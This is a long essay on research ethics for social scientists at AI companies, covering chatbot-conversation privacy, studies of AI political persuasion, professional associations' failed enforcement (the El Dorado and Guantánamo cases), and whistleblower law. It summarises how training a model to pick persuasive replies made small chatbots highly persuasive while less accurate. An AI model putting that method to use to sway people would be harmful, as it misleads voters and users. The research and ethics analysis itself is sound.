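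OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of posts from the same forum. The moderators cited this as the more ethical design because OpenAI had not manipulated anyone. The posters had not agreed to this use, but they had written in public. The American Anthropological Association says that observing activities in fully public spaces does not normally require prior consent.

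### Analysing private conversations

A conversation with a chatbot is not public. People ask about their symptoms and their marriages, and they describe relatives, patients and colleagues who have not consented. AI companies have dealt with this mostly by keeping people from reading the conversations. Anthropic, for example, shows researchers only the categories and totals that Clio and Insights produce.

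For its 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT, OpenAI also used software to classify messages from more than a million conversations, and no researcher read them. It left out deleted conversations, users who had opted out of model training on their chats, and users who gave their age as under 18. Zoë Hitzig, Tom Cunningham and the Harvard economist David Deming were among the authors, and Harvard's review board approved the study.

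The consent was still weak. Users had accepted a privacy policy that allows research, and those who had opted out of training were excluded, but nobody asked users whether they wanted to be in a study. By contrast, the people who talked to Anthropic's AI interviewer had agreed to take part, knowing the company's plans, and could decide what to leave out, which someone whose past conversations become data cannot do. But people who agree to an interview may differ from those who don't, so a company that wants to know what lonely or distressed users do will learn more from users' past conversations.

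Kramer and his colleagues had also argued that software counted the emotional words and no researcher saw the text. This protected privacy, but people were angry mainly about the manipulation. Analysing conversations that have already happened changes nobody's experience, so protecting privacy addresses more of the ethical concern in that case. Under the Common Rule, a researcher who never handles identifiable information is generally not doing research on human subjects, so even a federally funded university might not have to review such a study.

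*Attitudes Toward the Ethics of Research Using Social Media*, a review of studies of users' views, found agreement that researchers should not use names or direct quotations without consent, and that consent is hard to obtain in practice. Researchers can avoid names and quotations by reporting only categories and totals. This does less for users who object to the purpose of the research, such as workers who would rather not help a company find out which parts of their job it could automate.

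Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers owe regular users loyalty, care, good faith and candour, and can breach these duties even if nobody is hurt. These are the duties of a fiduciary, someone who, like a trustee, has undertaken to look after another person's interests and must not exploit the position. Lange reasons that developers control how an assistant behaves and what it remembers, that users cannot check any of this, and that the assistant presents itself as being on their side.

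If Lange is right, burying a research clause in a privacy policy is a failure of candour even when the analysis is harmless. But Lange also wants developers to monitor harm across their users, which they can hardly do without analysing conversations. Developers can do this candidly if they tell people plainly what they look for and let them opt out of everything except safety checks. Others dispute whether a company that also answers to its investors can be a fiduciary for its users. Lange's theory does not resolve that dispute, but a social scientist can promise candour to users before the legal question is settled.

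### The study of political persuasion

Consent and privacy do not protect people from what researchers learn by studying someone else. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far on how chatbots change political opinions. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers recruited 76,977 UK adults on Prolific. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, usually discussed it with one of 19 AI models instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. Conversations averaged nine minutes, and the statements covered 707 issues balanced between left and right.

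The team compared eight ways of arguing, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. This suggests that the Zurich team's profiling, the most intrusive part of its design, may have made its arguments little more persuasive, although results from a paid survey may not hold on a forum.

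Training increased persuasion more than personal data did. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict which reply would change someone's mind most, then had it pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies each time. This made a small free model that can run on a laptop at least as persuasive as a much larger version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

As the AI became more persuasive, it became less accurate. In the 500 conversations that the researchers' statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, opinions moved by 15.9 points. The AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7 percent of them were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 percent across the experiments. Lying did not seem to cause the gains in persuasion, since a model told to invent information was no more persuasive. Models that make more claims may just run out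 of accurate ones.

Participants were better protected than those in the Facebook and Zurich experiments. Boards at Oxford, MIT and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) approved the research. Everyone gave informed consent after reading a form that explained they might talk to an AI model, and everyone was debriefed. Even so, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later, so a debrief at the end of a session evidently does not fully restore people's earlier opinions.

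Voters outside the study by Hackenburg and colleagues are more likely to be harmed than its participants, because they may one day meet a chatbot built on its methods. The researchers acknowledged this risk, writing that people with little computing power could use these techniques to bypass the safeguards on commercial models and promote radical ideologies or stir up unrest in rival countries. They also made all of their code and replication materials public.

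The researchers published because they thought the risk was coming anyway and that others needed to know how it worked. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* says there is currently little evidence of malicious persuasion by AI at scale. The institute wants to understand what makes models persuasive before that changes, so that safeguards rest on evidence instead of speculation. Hackenburg and Margetts (2025) make the same case for protecting democracy in *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*. The UK government funded the study, and governments also try to influence opinion, so anthropologists' old question about a sponsor's purposes applies here too.

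The experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) already used the information strategy that earlier work had found most effective. Its AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, and 5.6 points further than people who had made it through a four-round persuasion contest. A political campaign could copy the strategy just as quickly, because it takes only a sentence or two of instructions.

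### Doing no harm to people outside the study

Researchers cannot apply "do no harm" literally to people whom their findings affect later, because they don't know who those people are and, as the AAA's 1995 commission noted, cannot choose who uses the findings. A study of how to argue with a chatbot user could help both a health service and a fraudster. Consent doesn't help either, because researchers cannot ask every future voter for permission to study persuasion. Those voters also have no interview to refuse, whereas villagers questioned beside armed soldiers could at least try to avoid one.

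The American Anthropological Association tells members to weigh "potential consequences and inadvertent impacts" before they begin, including long-term effects on communities, and accepts that keeping results private is sometimes the most ethical decision. It warns that information shared with a few people will probably spread. For example, the Zurich researchers withdrew their draft, but Retraction Watch had already downloaded a copy and linked to it.

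Researchers can weigh the parts of a study separately. Publishing the finding that facts persuade better than stories was justified, because manipulators could have discovered most of it in an afternoon and it gives voters a useful warning about chatbots that produce 20 confident claims in a few minutes. Releasing the code for training a cheap model to choose the most persuasive reply is harder to justify. Other scientists need the code to check the results, and a skilled team could rebuild the method from the description, but the code might save a less skilled team months. The paper's discussion warns about these misusers but does not weigh that danger against the benefits of releasing the code. Under the anthropologists' principle, the paper should have included that comparison explicitly, even if the decision stayed the same.

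The duty is more practical inside a company, which can test an update, watch its effects and withdraw it, than for an academic, who cannot recall a published result. Hackenburg and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, that were thought to be the same size and to differ only in their later training. The newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, but the share of its claims that were accurate was about 12.5 points lower. The researchers had told the models to persuade, so ordinary users may not have seen the same drop in accuracy. Still, a company's social scientists could run that comparison before a release, report who might be misled and object if the company went ahead.

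Social scientists can also consult people outside the company. *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media* proposes involving users in judging experiments on social media platforms. A panel of users could not consent on behalf of a billion others, but it might have told the Zurich researchers in one meeting that posing as a rape survivor was unacceptable. A panel of chatbot users would still leave out people who never use the product but whose jobs or elections it may change. US review boards are not meant to consider such long-range effects either.

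## Can a profession enforce its rules?

The Zurich researchers ignored their ethics committee's advice, and their university issued a formal warning. A professional association usually has even less power over researchers, because it does not employ them. The American Anthropological Association and the American Psychological Association both tried to judge complaints against members, but have since given up most of that work.

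### Anthropology's grievance procedure

The AAA adopted its grievance procedure in 1973, after the Thailand affair, in which two members of its ethics committee publicly condemned colleagues before hearing from them. The committee reviewed each complaint and made a recommendation to the board, which made the final decision. James Hill, who sat on the committee in 1980 and 1981, estimated that it received three to six cases a year. Most were quarrels between colleagues, usually over plagiarism. The next most common were disputes over promotion and tenure and disputes over who owned the data from contract research, which were about equally frequent. In some of the data disputes, an agency had kept findings secret or used them in ways the anthropologist thought unethical. An AI company's researchers could easily have the same complaint. Cases about harm to the people studied were rarer.

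The ethics committee of the American Anthropological Association (AAA) settled very little. It had no authority over anthropologists who were not AAA members. Four in ten members of both the committee and the AAA's board left each year, and most cases lapsed before the AAA acted. Hill thought the association's leaders disliked denouncing colleagues and feared lawsuits. He suggested that the committee was itself acting unethically by letting members believe it could resolve their grievances.

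The commission on ethics reported to the American Anthropological Association in 1995 that, under the association's procedure, no case had ever reached a final hearing and nobody had ever been sanctioned. The commission set five tests for an adjudication system, and the association failed all of them.

| Test | How the AAA failed it |
|---|---|
| Give the accused due process, with evidence, interviews and hearings | It had neither the money nor the expertise, and anyone it treated unfairly could sue |
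| Be able to impose meaningful sanctions | Its ethics statements did not name any |
| Have moral, if not legal, standing | It sent new members the code but never asked them to agree to it |
| Take on every appropriate claim | It could investigate only a few, which seemed to excuse the conduct it had no time to examine |
| Deliver what it promises | It implied that it would hold hearings and punish people, and attracted complaints that other bodies could have handled better |

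The AAA could have met the third test cheaply by having members sign the code when they joined. The other tests required money and power that it was unlikely to get. The commission considered keeping the AAA as a court of last resort, but even that would have required due process. In May 1995 the board stopped hearing complaints and focused on teaching ethics. Hill had proposed a compromise in which the committee would keep receiving cases without claiming to resolve them. The committee's interest might push the parties to settle, and it would learn what problems anthropologists were facing.

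### The El Dorado inquiry

Within six years the AAA was investigating a member anyway. In 2000 the journalist Patrick Tierney published *Darkness in El Dorado*, which accused two American scientists of mistreating the Yanomami, an indigenous people of the upper Amazon. Tierney wrote that the geneticist James Neel had put scientific curiosity ahead of medicine during a measles epidemic in 1968, and that dozens of people had died needlessly. He also accused the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon of tacitly encouraging violence and staging violent scenes for films. The book was widely publicized, and in 2001 the AAA appointed a task force to assess the charges.

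Glenn (2005), in *Anthropologists Rescind Report That Examined Allegations of Misconduct by Researchers*, recounts how the inquiry went wrong. Two members of the task force had already criticised Chagnon publicly, and another resigned because he had worked with him. When the AAA released a preliminary report, two of the six members objected that it contained material they had neither read nor approved. The final 2002 report rejected the charge that Neel had acted negligently in the epidemic but found merit in several of Tierney's other accusations. Meanwhile, the AAA's website carried comments that made new, unproven allegations against Chagnon.

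Thomas Gregor of Vanderbilt University and Daniel Gross of the World Bank argued that the American Anthropological Association (AAA) had in effect tried Chagnon without due process, despite having resolved in 1998 not to judge misconduct. In 2005 members voted 846 to 338 to rescind the association's acceptance of the task force's report. Jane Hill, who had chaired the task force, called the vote "an appalling message" to indigenous people and Latin American anthropologists, because it struck out the recommendations on how to treat people in the field. The vote also withdrew the AAA's endorsement of the finding that cleared Neel.

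Gross thought the scientists' universities should have examined the accusations through their review boards. But those boards mainly approve research in advance, and Neel's expedition took place six years before Congress required universities to have them. Robert Borofsky, who had written a book on the controversy, agreed that the inquiry was unfair but wanted the AAA to have a proper procedure ready before the next scandal. His proposal had merit, since the AAA had stopped adjudicating partly to avoid unfair trials and then held something close to one, but it still had no more money for fair trials than in 1995.

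### The psychologists' task force on interrogation

Unlike the anthropologists, the American Psychological Association (APA) had more than 120,000 members, many of whom needed a state licence, and an ethics office with paid staff. Its code contains both enforceable standards and principles that members should aspire to. *The relationship of foundational ethical principles to enforceable standards* (Knapp et al., 2026) calls on the APA to distinguish the two more carefully.

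In November 2004 *The New York Times* described a leaked Red Cross report alleging that psychologists at the US prison at Guantánamo Bay had taken part in coercion "tantamount to torture". The APA set up a task force, which met for three days in June 2005 and concluded that psychologists could ethically help with interrogations. Its 12 guidelines ruled out torture and cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. But the Justice Department had already defined torture so narrowly that physical pain counted only if it matched the pain of organ failure or death, and the press had reported this. The APA's board adopted the guidelines in an emergency session within a week.

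Critics had said for years that the Defense Department had influenced the guidelines, and in November 2014 the APA hired the law firm Sidley Austin to investigate. The lawyer David Hoffman led the investigation, and his *Independent Review Report to APA* (2015) draws on more than 50,000 documents and interviews with 148 people. It concludes that the APA's ethics director, Stephen Behnke, and other officials colluded with defence officials to keep the guidelines loose, mainly to "curry favor" with a department that employed many psychologists and funded much of their research.

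The collusion began with the choice of members. APA staff had recommended ten people, four of whom worked for the military. Debra Dunivin, the lead psychologist supporting interrogations at Guantánamo, then sent Behnke a letter naming candidates. The selection committee chose six defence psychologists and three others as voting members. Dunivin's husband, Russ Newman, ran the APA's most influential department and took part in the meeting, but nobody disclosed the conflict of interest. An early draft would have banned psychologists from using techniques that intentionally caused psychological distress, though with a big loophole. Morgan Banks, a senior Army psychologist on the task force, replaced it with handwritten wording that left out the ban.

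Hoffman's team found that APA officials had strong reasons to suspect abuse and avoided learning more, but it did not find that they knew about the government's programme of harsh interrogation.

### Why the machinery did not protect the rule

The ethics office that Behnke ran also handled complaints. Its rules allowed investigators to interview witnesses and look for documents, but they almost always read only what the two sides sent in. John Leso was an Army psychologist accused of setting up abusive interrogations at Guantánamo. The office kept complaints against him at a preliminary stage for six years, then closed them. A staff member reasoned that sleep deprivation, isolation and withholding food might not be unethical in themselves, depending on the situation and how long they lasted, while the APA was publicly calling its rules strict.

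The APA's ethics office handled the complaint against James Mitchell worse. Mitchell was a CIA contractor who later described on television how he had waterboarded prisoners. When the complaint arrived in 2005, the office found three members named James Mitchell and did not check whether he was one of them. He was, and he resigned from the APA nine months later with the complaint still pending.

An ethics office can only enforce what a rule forbids. Behnke and the defence officials had kept the guidelines vague, and his staff then relied on vague standards when they closed cases. The department that employed the accused psychologists also held most of the evidence, much of it secret. The APA's enforcement had been weakening since before the September 2001 attacks. In the 1990s its leaders decided that it had been too aggressive towards psychologists and wanted to reduce the risk of being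 sued by members it punished, and the number of cases fell sharply under Behnke.

New York's licensing authority declined to investigate Leso in 2010 because it did not consider advising interrogators to be the practice of psychology under state law. A licensed psychologist who designs persuasion tests for an AI company could fall outside a licensing board's authority for the same reason.

Military psychologists strongly dispute Hoffman's account. In an essay linked from the Society for Military Psychology's *Hoffman Report* page, Richard Kilburg argued that the investigators misrepresented interviews and were wrong that the APA wanted to curry favour. Three retired military psychologists who appear in the report sued the APA, Sidley Austin and Hoffman for defamation (Hockett, *DC high court issues concerning anti-SLAPP ruling*). The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026), which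 supports the defendants, wrote that an appeals court revived the suit in May 2026 and sent it back for the parties to gather evidence. The judges thought a jury could read a military guidance document from March 2005 as contradicting the report. They did not decide whether the report was accurate, and in June the defendants were asking for a rehearing. If military guidance already barred abuse, matching the APA's rules to it would look much less sinister, but this would not explain why staff failed to check which James Mitchell they were dealing with.

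### The ban and what followed

The APA accepted the findings. Susan McDaniel, who sat on the committee overseeing the review, said that collusion had influenced the task force's membership and its report, according to Social Science Space (2015). That August the APA's council voted overwhelmingly to ban psychologists from taking part in national security interrogations. Under the new rule, they may not "conduct, supervise, be in the presence of, or otherwise assist" these interrogations, even noncoercive ones (Roll Call, *APA Bans Psychologist Involvement in National Security Interrogations*). Supporters agreed at the last minute that psychologists could still advise the government on general interrogation policy, which may have won over some doubters.

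The ban is much easier to apply than the 2005 guidelines because it only requires finding out whether a psychologist took part, not how long a prisoner stayed awake or whether the treatment was degrading. *The New York Times* reported in December 2015 that the general responsible for Guantánamo had withdrawn psychologists from much of the work with detainees because of the ban. The following month, the Defense Department wrote to the APA asking it to consider several points about the ban. The APA had not disciplined anyone to get the psychologists withdrawn, and the department, which was not a member, could have ignored the ban. It probably complied because its psychologists cared about their standing in the profession, and some may have feared for their licences.

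The American Psychological Association (APA) has narrowed the complaints it accepts against members. In 2015 it said it would re-examine the work of its ethics office, as Psychiatric News reported. In 2018 it announced that it would accept complaints "only if there is no alternative forum", noting that it lacked a government's investigative powers. Pope (2018), in *The American Psychological Association Outsources Adjudication of Ethics Complaints*, warned that other bodies would judge psychologists by their own standards. Many state licensing boards have not adopted the APA's current code. A complaint about a company psychologist could go to the company's human resources department, which may see deception in research very differently than the APA does. Unless the APA decides that a human resources department does not count as an alternative forum, an AI company could judge a complaint about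 an experiment it ordered.

### Sociology's confidential procedure

The American Sociological Association still hears complaints. Its Committee on Professional Ethics handles them in confidence, can offer mediation, and can recommend penalties up to loss of membership. Confidentiality would have protected the Thailand specialists and Chagnon from unproven public accusations, and it makes colleagues more willing to complain about someone senior. But a secret reprimand does not warn future employers or participants, and outsiders cannot tell a committee that works from one that closes every case. Expelled sociologists would rarely lose their jobs, but they might sue the association. Justia's *U.S. D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries* describe a professor who sued an organisation and its president for defamation after it expelled him for allegedly breaching its code of conduct. The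 trial court dismissed the case, but the organisation still had to defend itself on appeal.

An association can avoid some of the difficulty of disciplining members by judging jobs instead of people, as the American Anthropological Association (AAA) did when it condemned the Human Terrain System. The AAA's 2007 commission on security work proposed checking job advertisements and warning members about risky jobs. These steps don't require a hearing, because no one is accused, but they do require enough public information about the job, which an AI company's advertisement may not provide.

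### Contracts, journals and funders

A contract clause is stronger than an ethics code because a court can enforce it. If a psychologist's contract guarantees outside ethics review, the psychologist can sue if the company skips it. Research participants usually can't, and few employees would sue a company they want to keep working for. The clause is more useful before any dispute, when the company's lawyers can tell a manager that the review is required. Well-known economists can probably get such a clause, but a new graduate who asks for one may lose the job offer.

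Journals can refuse or retract a paper that breaks their rules. This gives them influence over an economist on leave from a university, who will want publications when the leave ends, but almost none over a company that publishes its own research. Journals may act late, as the one that published Facebook's study of emotions did. Funders can stop paying, and conditions on federal money are the main reason American universities have review boards. But an AI developer that pays for its own research has no outside funder.

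### Whistleblower laws

California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, has been in force since January 2026. According to the text published by FindLaw, a developer may not punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, or use a contract to prevent them from doing so. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and send the reports to their directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

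Most harms that social scientists study fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a single incident must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. The incident must also be of a particular kind, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The whistleblower protection for this kind of risk therefore doesn't cover a psychologist who finds that a chatbot makes lonely people dependent, or an economist whose paper on job losses never comes out of review.

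According to Public.law's copy of *Labor Code section 1107*, protection for reporting catastrophic risks also covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. A social scientist who evaluates a model's ability to deceive its developer might qualify, but contractors and outside evaluators do not. A separate protection covers all employees who report that a company has broken the law. SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, so an employee who worked on a safety report could use this protection to report a false claim in it.

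The protection may also be weak in practice. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, for companies whose revenue can exceed $500 million. The institute expects employees who sue to be able to win damages, but Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law for not providing compensatory or punitive damages and predicts long disputes over what employees can recover. The statute mentions legal fees and injunctions and leaves other remedies to existing law. In January 2026, *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit*, a guide from the California legal publisher CEB, described the federal proposals as stalled.

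European law covers more of what social scientists would report. Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems that distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission's AI Office opened a channel in November 2025 for reporting breaches of the Act. It gave 2 August 2026 as the date from which the EU's whistleblower directive would protect people who report them. The directive also covers contractors, former staff and, as the Institute for Law & AI notes, relatives who might suffer retaliation. A psychologist in Paris who found that a chatbot manipulated vulnerable users might have a protected way to report it, but a colleague in San Francisco probably could not rely on European law against an American employer.

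### Speaking together

Employees can also act together without an association. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter to the US government, had 1,134 signatures on its first day. The signatories worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and elsewhere. They wanted the world to be able to slow AI research if it had to, because no company or country wanted to slow down alone. Some press coverage, such as ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), described the letter more broadly as a call to slow down.

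Signing the letter was not especially risky. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed, so junior employees who did so were often agreeing with senior management. The letter is therefore poor evidence that staff can safely criticise their employers together. It also committed the signatories to nothing, unlike the pledge of the Network of Concerned Anthropologists.

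John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a good reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier* anyway. He wrote that the letter helps to establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed, meaning that people know about the concern and know that others do too. A letter in which social scientists promised to turn down covert experiments on users could establish the same kind of knowledge about refusal. It would be much harder to sign than *Pacing the Frontier*, because every signatory would be giving an employer a reason to hire someone else.

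## Which obligations could social scientists in AI keep?

Social scientists who wanted to write that promise could draw on several codes that already cover work on AI. The best known in computing belongs to the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists and programmers. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) adapted that code for people who work on AI and kept most of its wording. AAAI requires its members to follow its version and also recommends it to students, instructors, "influencers" and anyone else whose use of AI affects others.

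### What the computing codes require

The AAAI code requires members to report any sign that a system might cause harm, and they may have to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing. They should assess the situation carefully first, because a mistaken report can also do harm. Members who evaluate systems owe objective, credible findings to users and the public as well as to their employer. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developer should either reassess it often or not release it. Members should ultimately rely on their own ethical judgement when deciding whether to accept an assignment.

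Under AAAI's code, members should keep trade secrets, research data and unpublished papers confidential unless these are evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's rules or the code. Even then, they should show the evidence only to the appropriate authorities. A court enforcing a contract may not accept this exception, so a psychologist who sent a regulator evidence of a breach of the code, but not of any law, could still face a lawsuit.

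AAAI's code is much less useful to someone who runs experiments on people. Its principles of conduct don't cover consent forms, deception or debriefing. The privacy rule forbids using personal information for a new purpose without the person's consent, so a company would need participants to agree before it trained a model on conversations it had collected for a study. The code also gives researchers no right to publish their findings.

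### The psychologists' draft

The American Psychological Association has been revising its ethics code for most of a decade. In February 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT was released, University of Georgia professor Linda Campbell became chair of an 11-person task force on the code's first major revision in 15 years (University of Georgia, *Professor leads next revision of association's ethics code*, 2018).

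A task force's December 2024 draft of the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* lists artificial intelligence among the areas it covers. The comment period closed on 19 March 2025, according to *Global Developments in Ethics Relevant to Psychology*, a bulletin from the International Association of Applied Psychology. The Society of Addiction Psychology (2025) reported that the task force had received more than 2,650 comments and expected to finish reviewing them by early 2026, then publish a new draft.

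The American Psychological Association still seems to be some way from adopting a new ethics code. Its *February 2026 Council Meeting Highlights* (2026) list votes on subjects from antisemitism to palliative care, but none on the code. The programme for its August convention included a session on the current draft and the comments. In October, the only open call on its *Welcome to APA's Portal for Comments* page was about child maltreatment. The December 2024 draft therefore appears to be the latest public version.

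One ethics code for psychologists contains eight principles and ten sections of enforceable standards. Under one of the principles, psychologists who help develop technologies such as conversational AI should make reasonable efforts to prevent or correct uses that treat people unjustly. But the principles are not enforceable, so a psychologist who ignored this one would face no penalty.

The standards have more force, though a company could dispute how some of them apply. Before an experiment, psychologists must tell participants eight things, including the purpose, the limits of confidentiality and whom to contact. The sponsor is not on the list. Psychologists must also mention foreseeable factors that might influence someone's willingness to take part. Many people would want to know that an AI company was paying for the study, so a careful psychologist would name the company under this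 rule, but the company's lawyers might disagree. Psychologists may skip consent for archival research if they protect confidentiality and the research is unlikely to cause distress or harm. An AI company could claim this exception for its stored conversations, though few users think of them as an archive.

Another standard would have psychologists make reasonable efforts to give a community's representatives the reports on research about that community. Researchers studying a Reddit forum could give reports to its moderators, but a billion chatbot users have no representatives. When an employer's demands conflict with the code, psychologists must explain the conflict, state their commitment to the code and try to resolve the conflict. That standard does not cover what to do if the employer refuses, whereas the 1988 guidelines for practising anthropologists required members to leave.

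Neither the AAAI principles nor the draft's standard on conflicts with employers covers what a researcher should get in writing before accepting a job, such as who decides on publication, who reviews the experiments and what else the company may do with the data. According to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), the American Psychological Association's council adopted more specific guidelines for operational psychologists, who work in national security, defence and public safety. The association could write similar guidelines for psychologists at AI companies, probably much faster than it can rewrite the whole code.

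### Four questions

Employees have to be able to keep any new rules. Four questions help to sort the possible obligations. Can the scientist tell whether they have met the obligation? Can they meet it without the employer's permission? Can an outsider check whether they have met it? Who bears the burden of meeting it? The anthropologists' 2007 grid compared jobs rather than obligations.

| Obligation | Can the scientist tell? | Without the employer's permission? | Can an outsider check? | Who bears the cost? |
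|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell participants the sponsor and purpose | Yes | No, but they can refuse to run the study | Yes, from the consent form | Mostly the company |
| Get independent review of experiments | Yes | No, but they can refuse to start | Yes, if the paper names the board | The company, in time and fees |
| Agree publication terms in writing and disclose them with the results | Yes | No | Only if the results appear | The company, which gives up some control, and a candidate who may lose the offer |
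| Declare pay and shares | Yes | Usually | Partly, since pay is private | The scientist, slightly |
| Refuse compartmented work | Only if the company answers honestly | Yes | Rarely | The scientist |
| Refuse a short list of named uses | Yes for their own tasks, not for later reuse | Yes | Rarely | The scientist |
| Put dissent on record | Yes | Yes, inside the company | Only with access to the record | The scientist |
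| Report serious danger | Often unclear | Yes | The authority that receives the report can | The scientist, who may lose the job |
| Prevent all misuse | No | No | No | Nobody can meet it at any cost |

Outsiders can easily check whether a study named its sponsor and was reviewed by an independent board, but a scientist needs the company's cooperation for both. Scientists can refuse work and record their dissent on their own, but they may lose a promotion or a job for it, and the public will rarely know. A code made up only of refusals would therefore put members' careers at risk while almost no one else noticed. Refusal still matters because scientists can fall back on it when the company won't agree to conditions.

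**Independent review.** An approval covers only the plan the board saw. The Zurich researchers switched to personalised arguments without going back to their committee, and an outsider who saw only the approval number could not have known. Researchers should publish the approved plan with their results so that readers can compare it with the actual study.

If researchers disclose the publication terms only with their results, readers never see the terms of a study that goes unpublished. Researchers can instead register the study before it starts and include the terms in the register entry. If the paper is missing a year later, readers will know that the company had a right to delay or veto publication and can ask whether it used that right.

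AI companies withhold a lot of information from their own staff to protect trade secrets, so a psychologist who insisted on knowing everything about the next model could hardly work at one. More realistically, a psychologist could promise to decline any study unless the company discloses the study's purpose, any outside client, and which teams will receive the data. The company could still lie, as the CIA did by using foundations to hide its involvement, but a psychologist who asked and was deceived has not broken the promise.

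Social scientists in AI could refuse to work on a list of named uses. Psychologists already have a similar refusal. Carll, in *Revision of APA Ethics Code*, reports that the American Psychological Association's council wrote into the code a definition of torture as any act that intentionally inflicts severe physical or mental pain or suffering. The 2024 draft keeps the ban on torture, but someone has to decide what counts as "severe". A list for AI should avoid such words and name tasks, as the association's ban on national security interrogations does. "No experiments on users who have not been told" and "no political persuasion for a client" are much clearer than "no harmful manipulation", which would start an argument about harm.

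**Serious danger.** The AAAI rule covers any sign of a risk that might result in harm, which for a product with a billion users includes almost every unfavourable result. If a psychologist reported all of them, people would soon stop reading the reports. The duty is easier to keep if it starts from the scientist's own evidence, such as findings that a chatbot is likely to lead people to kill themselves, or proof that managers misstated a result to a regulator. A psychologist has no special ability to judge whether a model could help build a weapon, and should take that worry to someone who does. Whistleblower law protects only some of these reports, so the scientist should get legal advice before reporting anything outside the company.

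No researcher can prevent all misuse of a published finding, so no one could keep a code that required it. AAAI's code is more realistic because it requires people to undo or reduce unintended harm as far as possible. Social scientists who release a method or dataset can also publish how they weighed its risks against its benefits, which Hackenburg and colleagues did not do.

### A persuasion trial, from offer to publication

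Suppose an AI company offers a psychologist a one-year contract to test how well its chatbots change people's opinions. The trial will recruit 3,000 adults through a website for paid studies and put 1,000 in each of three groups. One group will discuss a government policy with the company's current model, another will discuss it with a new model the company plans to release, and a control group will chat about something unrelated. Everyone will rate their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The contract lets the company delay publication by up to 90 days.

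The psychologist has the most bargaining power before signing, so they first ask who will receive the data. The company names its safety team, which wants to limit how persuasive its models become, and its training team. The training team is a worry because the trial will produce 2,000 persuasive conversations, each with a rating before and after, which the company could use to train a chatbot to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations for this, about as many as 28 such trials would produce. One trial is not much of a danger, but a company that runs one every fortnight would have enough in just over a year. The psychologist asks for a clause that limits use of the data to measuring and reducing persuasion, and would decline the job if the company would not explain why the training team wanted the data.

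The psychologist also gives the company a list of tasks they will refuse, including covert experiments on users and political persuasion for a client. The company has no such plans, so agreeing is easy. Agreeing would have been much harder if the psychologist had waited until a client was offering money.

The 90-day delay needs more care. The psychologist expects to submit a draft on 1 March, the company plans to launch the new model on 15 April, and the country votes on 20 May. Ninety days from 1 March is 30 May, so the public might not learn how persuasive the model is until 45 days after the launch and ten days after the election. The contract also doesn't specify whether a revised draft restarts the 90 days. If it does, two revisions could extend the delay to 270 days.

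The psychologist asks for a delay that starts with the first draft, never restarts and ends no later than launch day. If the company accepts everything except the last condition, the psychologist could reasonably sign as long as the register entry states the delay, because a fixed delay is far better than an open-ended one. Someone who thought the election was the main reason for doing the trial could just as reasonably refuse.

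Declaring pay is simpler. The psychologist will state in both the register entry and the paper that they work for the company and own its shares. They could also ask to be paid in cash instead of shares, which would remove one reason to hope for a flattering result.

Independent review takes five weeks. The board is mainly concerned about the 2,000 participants who will hear arguments designed to change their minds. If the models make ten checkable claims in each conversation and a fifth of them are inaccurate, participants will hear about 4,000 inaccurate claims. The board therefore requires the company to check the claims and send each participant corrections, because participants could not tell from a general warning at the end that the AI may have made mistakes which claims to disbelieve. The check will miss some errors, but participants will still be much better off.

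A manager then objects to naming the company and the purpose on the consent form, because people may drop out. The psychologist can calculate how much precision the study would lose. Suppose that changes in opinion have a standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary from person to person, of 20 points. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference between two groups is 1.96 × √(20²/1,000 + 20²/1,000), or about 1.75 points. If a tenth of the participants leave after reading the form and the company does not replace them, each group falls to 900 and the margin rises to about 1.85 points. This small loss of precision is worth accepting to keep the form honest. The manager's better argument is that people who know an AI company is testing persuasion may resist it. But this should affect both persuasion groups in much the same way, so it would distort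 the comparison between the old and new models less than the estimate of how persuasive either one is.

Halfway through, a sales manager asks the psychologist to replace the policy question with one about a real referendum, because a campaign wants to buy the results. The list rules this out, so the psychologist refuses. The manager may then give the task to somebody else, so an individual refusal can guarantee that the psychologist keeps the promise but not that the work stops.

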